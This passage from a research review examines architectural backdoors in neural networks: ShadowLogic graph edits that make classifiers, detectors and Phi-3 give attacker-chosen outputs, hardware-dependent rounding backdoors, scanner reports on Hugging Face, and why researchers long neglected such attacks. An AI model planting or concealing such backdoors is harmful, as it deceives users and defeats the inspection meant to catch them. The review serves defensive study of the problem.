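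An attacker can add a backdoor without controlling the compiler if the model's computational graph is in a file that anyone can edit. Developers often export finished models to formats such as ONNX, which store the graph together with the weights. In October 2024, the AI security company HiddenLayer (2024) announced ShadowLogic, a method of adding a backdoor to such a file.

HiddenLayer demonstrated the attack on three models. An image classifier labeled every picture containing the trigger as a tench, a kind of fish. An object detector stopped reporting a person when a cup was also in view, so an everyday object in front of a camera could serve as the trigger. Microsoft's small language model Phi-3 wrote a fixed sentence that the researchers had chosen. The attacker could therefore choose the output, which Miah and Bi's backdoor did not allow.

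HiddenLayer demonstrated these backdoors but did little to measure how reliably they work. The main test of the image classifier used 11 pictures, each with and without the trigger, and HiddenLayer gave no success rates for the other two models. It also said that the backdoors persist through fine-tuning, which is plausible for a backdoor in the graph, but its report contained no fine-tuning experiment. Childress and colleagues write that ShadowLogic even survives full retraining on ImageNet, which the report doesn't mention. Ring and Divyanshu (2025) returned to the method for HiddenLayer that August in *Persistent Backdoors*.

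### Backdoors that depend on the hardware

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (January 2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues made image classifiers that give different answers to the same picture on different graphics processors. The attack changes the weights, not the architecture, but as with the compiler attacks, testing can miss it if the model is tested in a different setup from the one where it is used. A company might check a suspicious picture on a cheap development machine and see the correct answer, while its production server gets it wrong.

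The cause is rounding again. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the last digits of the sum, and different processors add in different orders. In one example, a sum that should be 1 came out as 0.99999994 on one Nvidia processor and 0.99999905 on another. Such small differences normally don't change the model's answer, but they can if an attacker adjusts the weights until the model is almost undecided about one chosen picture.

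The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on every pair of processors that calculated differently, and the models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. However, success rates fell when the attack had to work on more pictures, and with five it was largely ineffective. A single step of fine-tuning on clean data also reduced the success rate to 6% or less, whereas an architectural backdoor can survive complete retraining.

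### Whether any exist in the wild

Researchers made all of these backdoors. The obvious place to look for any made by others is Hugging Face, where the security company Protect AI has scanned models since October 2024. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), its scanner had checked 4.47 million model versions by 1 April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models.

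This number covers issues of every kind, including files that could run code on the user's computer, which the scanner flags regardless of intent. Childress and colleagues mention the number in their introduction as if all the issues were signs of architectural backdoors. Protect AI says that it identified "additional architectural backdoors" but doesn't say how many.

The scanner's warning of an architectural backdoor is also weak evidence that one exists. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, which explains the scanner's warnings, describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. Many harmless networks have parallel paths, and Langford and colleagues had already found that part of a popular object detector looked much like a backdoor.

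The flagged models look more like false alarms than attacks. Childress and colleagues give the example of the file SoccerTwos.onnx. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* describes SoccerTwos as a football game in which students on the free course train agents to play against each other. The scanner also flags other people's versions, including four files in giggling-squid's *poca-SoccerTwos*. It is far more likely that the exercise produces graphs that trigger the scanner than that many students independently planted backdoors in their agents.

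When a user asked about a similar warning, in hugging-joe's *security warning on model.onnx*, the model's makers replied that they believed it was a false positive and pointed to their public conversion code. In July 2026, the scanner also marked an NVIDIA model as suspicious for the same reason, according to Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, but the listing includes no trigger or example of misbehaviour.

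Confirming a backdoor requires finding an input that activates the suspicious path and showing that the model then misbehaves. Childress and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no public analysis had done this for any of the flagged models, so they call the models suspicious rather than confirmed cases. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a working backdoor would have no visible effect until its owner used it.

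## Why architecture-level backdoors were little studied

Most researchers who designed backdoor attacks targeted the data or the weights, although the architecture seems an attractive target. Unlike a weight backdoor, an architectural backdoor can survive retraining from scratch on clean data. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must know | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch | Who could detect it |
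|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, face recognition | a few training photographs | nothing about the model | not tested | returns if the poison is still in the data | someone with the training data or the weights |
| Gu and colleagues, street signs | data and training | the user's task and architecture | survived while the user kept the early layers | gone if the data are clean | someone with the weights, though many methods fail |
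| Kurita and colleagues, BERT | weights of a pretrained model | roughly what the user's task is | mostly survived | gone | someone who tries every word as a trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, AI agents | 0.1% of the pretraining text | nothing about the weights | survived | returns if the text is the same | hard, because the trigger can vary |
| Hong and colleagues, hand-edited weights | finished weights | the weights and some sample pictures | survived in their tests, vanished in a later one | gone | someone with the original weights |
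| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | random numbers used in training | the training method | survives new output weights | gone if the new random numbers are honest | no efficient detector, under cryptographic assumptions |
| Langford and colleagues, image classifiers | fixed operations in the architecture | neither the user's data nor the weights | survives | survives | someone who inspects the computational graph |
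| Küchler and colleagues, shared servers | operations that mix users' data | the finished model | not tested | trigger probably stops working | someone who traces data through the graph |
| Clifford and colleagues, compiler | the compiled program | the compiler | survives if the user compiles with the same compiler | the same | someone who analyses the compiled program, with difficulty |

Whether a backdoor survives retraining depends on what the user keeps. Miah and Bi write that a poisoned backdoor no longer works once the user discards the weights, but this is true only if the user also discards the poisoned data. A supermarket that retrained its scale on the same stickered photographs would reintroduce the backdoor.

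Some backdoors in the architecture would probably not survive retraining. In Küchler and colleagues' attack, the trigger detector checks for a value that the attacker calculates in advance using the finished model's weights. Retraining would change that value, so the model would probably stop detecting the trigger. The operations that copy other users' data would remain in the architecture, where an inspector could find them.

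The last column mostly reflects how well detectors have done so far. Only Goldwasser and colleagues' case has a proof that detection is infeasible. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that an earlier definition of a backdoor was informal and gave no guarantee about detection.

### What researchers neglected

Researchers did not neglect white-box attackers who change weights, since they had studied several such attacks by the end of 2018.

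The claim of neglect is much closer to the truth for architecture-level backdoors, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. In 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues found two related works, the signature checker and an attack on compiled networks called DeepPayload. There were at least four others.

In *PoTrojan* (2018), Zou, Shi and colleagues added neurons to finished image classifiers. In one of their toy networks, which converted four-digit binary numbers to decimal, one added neuron changed the answer 15 to 14 and left the other 15 answers unchanged. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack by Clements and colleagues that modified the activation function, the fixed function $\phi$ in each layer. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an early survey that was later updated, describes two more attacks. Tang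 and colleagues attached a small malicious network to the victim's network, and another team replaced a narrow part of a network with a malicious one.

These attacks changed the structure of a network, but at least some of them still depended on learned weights. Tang and colleagues trained their extra network, and Zou and colleagues' neurons detected the trigger from the outputs of the host network's learned layers. Retraining everything from scratch would presumably have disabled both. A backdoor designed to survive such retraining seems to have been new in 2022.

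There seems to be no count of publications that separates attacks on the architecture from the rest, so the closest substitute is what surveys cover. Li and colleagues discuss dozens of poisoning attacks, six attacks on weights and three on the structure. *Backdoor Learning Resources* (THUYimingLi, 2020), a reading list kept by Li, includes at least 50 poisoning attacks on image and video classifiers from 2021 to 2023 alone. Li also wrote his doctoral thesis on poisoning, which may have influenced what he collected. *BackdoorMBTI* (2024), a benchmark paper, cites nine works on data poisoning, five on attackers who control the training, and three on attackers who modify the model directly. These numbers depend on what the authors chose to cite, but poisoning dominates in all three sources.

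The size of the whole field matters too. Abad and colleagues counted papers on backdoor defences at nine leading conferences on AI and security.

| Year | Defence papers |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2019 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 15 |
| 2022 | 24 |
| 2023 | 51 |
| 2024 | 48 |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 36 |

Only 22 of these 181 papers appeared before 2022. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues published their attack, researchers had barely begun to study defences of any kind, so it is not very surprising that they had overlooked the architecture.

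The neglect is harder to excuse in later years. Another 135 papers appeared from 2023 to 2025, yet in 2025 Childress and colleagues still called architectural backdoors "under-examined" and noted that earlier surveys had concentrated on data and weights. Abad and colleagues define backdoor attacks as attacks during training, which leaves out backdoors written into a network's definition. *ArcGen* (2025) aims for a detector that works across many architectures, but calls poisoning the primary way to insert a backdoor. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) considers only backdoors from poisoned training data.

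Miah and Bi complained that architecture-level backdoors were neglected but did not explain why, and no study appears to have tested any explanation. A few researchers have said why they left the architecture out of their own work. The other explanations are inferences from what people published.

### An added part is easier to see

The best-documented explanation is that people can see an added structure, whereas a changed weight is one number among millions. Gu and colleagues and the TrojAI organisers relied on this assumption, and Li and colleagues made the same assumption about outsourced training. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* says that Zou and colleagues' attack has an obvious limitation, which is that extra neurons are easier to detect.

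Researchers stated this reason themselves, so it very likely influenced what they studied, whether or not it was correct.

Zou and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that a customer would not notice a few extra neurons as long as the network worked normally. In their scenario, the seller delivers the network as compiled code or built into a chip, so the customer can't inspect its structure. Li and colleagues also limited their own assumption by accepting that an attacker who supplies a finished model can change its structure.

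In the later code-review studies, most reviewers missed the backdoors, which supports Zou and colleagues. The assumption is therefore reasonable only for buyers who check the structure carefully, and few seem to.

### Poisoning needs less access

Chen and colleagues called poisoning a "weak and realistic" scenario. Being "weak" counts in the scenario's favor here, because more people can carry out an attack that requires little power.

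Researchers who wanted their results to apply widely had another good reason to study poisoning. Li and colleagues' survey describes three situations, in order of increasing attacker control: the user trains on someone else's data, uses someone else's training service, or adopts someone else's model. An attack that needs control only of the data can work in all three. By their account, an attack on the model's structure works only in the third.

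This can explain why poisoning received more attention than attacks on the model itself, but not why researchers studied attacks on the weights more than attacks on the architecture, since anyone who publishes a finished model controls both.

An attack on the architecture also needs less access than it seems to. The attacker can post the code for a network and wait for someone to copy it, just as a poisoner can post pictures online and wait for someone to collect them. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that engineers often copy code for networks. The poisoner's main advantage is that the victim only has to collect a few bad files among thousands of good ones, while an attack on the architecture requires the victim to choose a particular network.

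Chen and colleagues base "realistic" on their judgement of what attackers can reach, not on a count of real attacks. Surveys of industry practitioners might show whether companies worry more about poisoned data than about altered architectures, but they would not show how often either attack happens or why researchers chose their topics.

### The BadNets template

Li and colleagues write that almost all later poisoning attacks built on BadNets. Benchmarks then made these attacks easy to reuse.

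*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) evaluated 16 defences in 122,236 experiments, covering 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning ratio. The researchers used the BackdoorBench software because it already provided most of what they needed, and they kept its default settings for all eight attacks, none of which was architectural.

Abad and colleagues criticise this reliance on familiar tests. They found that researchers had tested the vast majority of defences only on older attacks that use wrong labels, and had tested more than 73% of defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their own evaluation included more than 3,000 experiments and five attacks, but it also left out architectural backdoors.

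This is good evidence that people who develop defences tend to reuse existing attacks. We can only infer that the same habit kept them away from the architecture, and it does not explain the behaviour of people who design attacks, who need to come up with something new. Langford and colleagues list several attacks that differ greatly from the BadNets method. In 2021, researchers planted backdoors through the loss function and through the order of the training examples. In 2022, others used data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training examples. Although these researchers were looking for new methods, their backdoors were still in the weights.

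### If attackers can change the code

A security researcher might object that an attacker who can change a model's code does not need a backdoor in the network, because they could simply write a program that steals files or takes over the computer. This objection may explain why researchers rarely studied architectural backdoors. No source gives it as the reason, so this is an inference, but Langford and colleagues designed their scenario around the objection.

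Developers often distribute models as computational graphs, which can contain only a limited set of operations and can't run arbitrary programs. If the user also checks the code for obvious tricks and runs the model in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, an attacker can change the model's answers but do little else. A backdoor in the architecture then becomes worthwhile.

This is a good answer for careful users, but someone who runs a stranger's code without such precautions has a more urgent problem than a misclassified image. An attacker who can get malicious code onto a user's machine doesn't need to hide anything in a neural network. Langford and colleagues mention, for example, a compromised component that forced many users of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, to reinstall a version of it in late 2022.

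The objection was also stronger in 2022 than it is now, because the original attack by Bober-Irizar and colleagues relied on operations that the ONNX format did not support. Langford and colleagues removed this limitation in 2024, and HiddenLayer added backdoors directly to exported graphs the same year.

### Trust in retraining

People who retrain a network on their own data may think this removes anything an attacker put there. Langford and colleagues suggest that users "may perceive training in their own environment to be safe". If researchers shared this view, they would not have looked for backdoors that survive retraining.

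There is little evidence that researchers had considered backdoors in the architecture and dismissed them. Bober-Irizar and colleagues correctly write that discarding the weights "of course" discards a backdoor in them, but they don't show that anyone had ruled out a backdoor in the architecture. More likely, the question rarely came up. Most attacks were aimed at people who use or fine-tune a finished model, because the main reason to download one is to avoid the cost of training.

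An architectural backdoor has an advantage over BadNets only when the user trains the model further. Langford and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to use a private road without being identified. The road's owner downloads a model that reads number plates and fine-tunes it on local photographs. The driver therefore needs a backdoor that will still react to a sticker after this training, as an architectural backdoor would but a weight backdoor might not. This case is plausible but narrower than the street signs and office doors that motivated the earlier work.

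### Doubts about the harm

Küchler and colleagues write that the immediate real-world impact of attacks that change predictions "has remained unclear". Their own attack targets other users of a shared server, so it is clearer who would be harmed.

Their doubt can't explain why researchers studied the architecture less than the weights, because it applies equally to BadNets and most other backdoors. Researchers still published dozens of papers on misclassified pictures.

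The first architectural backdoors, which Küchler and colleagues call "relatively weak", may have been able to do too little to interest other researchers. This could have slowed research between 2022 and 2024, but it is a less convincing explanation for earlier years, because Zou and colleagues could already make a network give a label of their choice in 2018.

### Separate research communities

Architecture-level backdoors may also have been little studied because the people who knew most about hidden changes to programs and chips did not work on machine learning. This is an inference too, but the papers provide some support for it. Zou and colleagues based their attack on hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a computer chip. DeepPayload appeared at a conference on software engineering.

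Researchers also repeatedly missed one another's work. Zou and colleagues presented their attack as the first of its kind, but Li and colleagues' survey later credited Tang and colleagues with the first. Bober-Irizar and colleagues cited neither. Zou and colleagues may have made their paper harder to find by writing that they did not modify the "existing architecture", although they added neurons and connections to it.

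The later research depended heavily on what the few people connecting these subjects chose to study. Ilia Shumailov, for example, co-wrote Bober-Irizar and colleagues' paper, its 2024 successor, and the papers on the compiler attack ImpNet and the attack on shared servers.

Security researchers did work on backdoor defences, however. Of the 181 defence papers that Abad and colleagues counted, 48 appeared at security conferences. Any missing expertise would have to be narrower, such as knowledge of compilers and program analysis. Küchler and colleagues showed what that knowledge can contribute by building a checker that adapts information-flow tracking, an established security method, to neural networks.

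### Whether the low priority was reasonable

Researchers had good reasons to concentrate on data and weights. Poisoning lets an attacker affect a model without persuading anyone to adopt an unusual network. Weight backdoors are hard to find and remove, whereas a user who suspects an architectural backdoor can replace or cut out the suspicious part. Until 2022, attackers also had little to gain from targeting the architecture unless their victims retrained the whole network. Nobody has publicly confirmed a real attack that used an architectural backdoor.

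The case has become weaker since then, because later attacks gave the attacker more control and extended the harm to other users. Engineers may also not suspect unfamiliar parts of a network. Langford and colleagues call architecture design partly "alchemy", because engineers often choose a design for its performance without being able to fully explain why it works.

Architectural backdoors deserved some attention, even if less than poisoning. Because the main benchmarks left them out, a detector could score well without being tested on one. Including a few would not have required a large change in priorities. If the TrojAI organisers had put architectural backdoors in 1% of their 19,264 networks, they would have had more than 190 examples for testing detectors.
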